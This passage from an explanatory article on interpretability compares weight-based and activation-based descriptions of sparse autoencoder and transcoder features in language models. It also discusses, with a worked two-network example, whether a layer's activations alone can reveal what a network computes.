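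Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the features in each layer of two Gemma 2 models met these conditions. That share depends on the cut-offs they chose, and the spelling condition makes features that promote synonyms less likely to qualify. In Llama-3.1-8B, early-layer features mostly matched particular input tokens, while late-layer features mostly matched particular output tokens. The texts that activate a late-layer feature may therefore be a poor guide to what it does.

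Liu and Deng set individual features to zero and measured how much the score of each feature's top token changed. In 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, removing a semantic feature had a larger effect than removing a non-semantic one. The median effect was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. These results are good evidence that the weights predict direct effects on the output. But Liu and Deng tested each feature on the prompt that activated it most, where removing it makes the biggest difference, so its typical effect is probably smaller.

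Golimblevskaia and colleagues use weights in a similar way for transcoder features. Their WeightLens method uses a feature's weights to find tokens likely to activate it, then keeps those that do. They report that the resulting descriptions are at least as good as those from existing methods for features that respond to a token regardless of context. For features that depend on context, weights alone can be misleading.

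Descriptions from weights are worse at predicting activations than descriptions from top examples. In Puri and colleagues' comparison, descriptions based only on the tokens a feature promotes had a clarity of 0.38, compared with 0.57 for descriptions from top examples, but their faithfulness was higher, at 0.29 compared with 0.21. A full account of a feature probably needs both kinds of description, since top examples show what activates it and weights show its effects.

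### Do activations determine the computation?

Some researchers argue that activations can't show what a network computes, however many examples one collects. Two networks can have identical activations in one layer and use them differently. Suppose the layer has two neurons, one for colour and one for shape, and two networks share it:

| Object | Activations | Output of network P | Output of network Q |
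|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 |

Network P outputs the first activation, so it uses only colour. Network Q outputs max(0, first + second − 1), so it detects red squares. Any method that examines only this layer must produce the same result for both networks.

An SAE trained on the layer would probably learn one feature for each object. It could then represent a red square with a single activation of about 1.4. Separate features for "red" and "square" would need two activations of 1, and training penalises the larger total. "Red square" is a good description of what network Q detects, but network P never uses that combination.

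The activations may also reflect patterns in the data that the network doesn't use. Suppose ten neurons together approximate the square of a number, and the next layer uses only the direction that gives the result. Other directions in the ten neurons' layer could still have coherent top examples, and a researcher might spend a long time explaining them.

Some reply that activations are still a sensible place to start, because later layers depend on the information they contain. Researchers can then check how the network uses the features they find. In network P, the "red square" and "red circle" features have the same effect on the output, so a researcher who measured those effects could merge the two features into "red". Others reply that it is informative to know that a layer distinguishes red squares, even if the network divides up the information differently.

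Supporters of the argument answer that these checks rely on later computation, so anyone who uses them accepts that activations alone aren't enough. They also point out that interventions are an imperfect check, because changing a nearby direction has nearly the same effect as changing the one the network uses.

The two-network example proves that activations don't always determine a network's computation. It doesn't show how often this leads to wrong explanations in large models, and supporters accept that the argument isn't decisive. To measure how often it happens, researchers would need networks whose computation they already know, so that they could compare the features found from activations with the ones the network uses.
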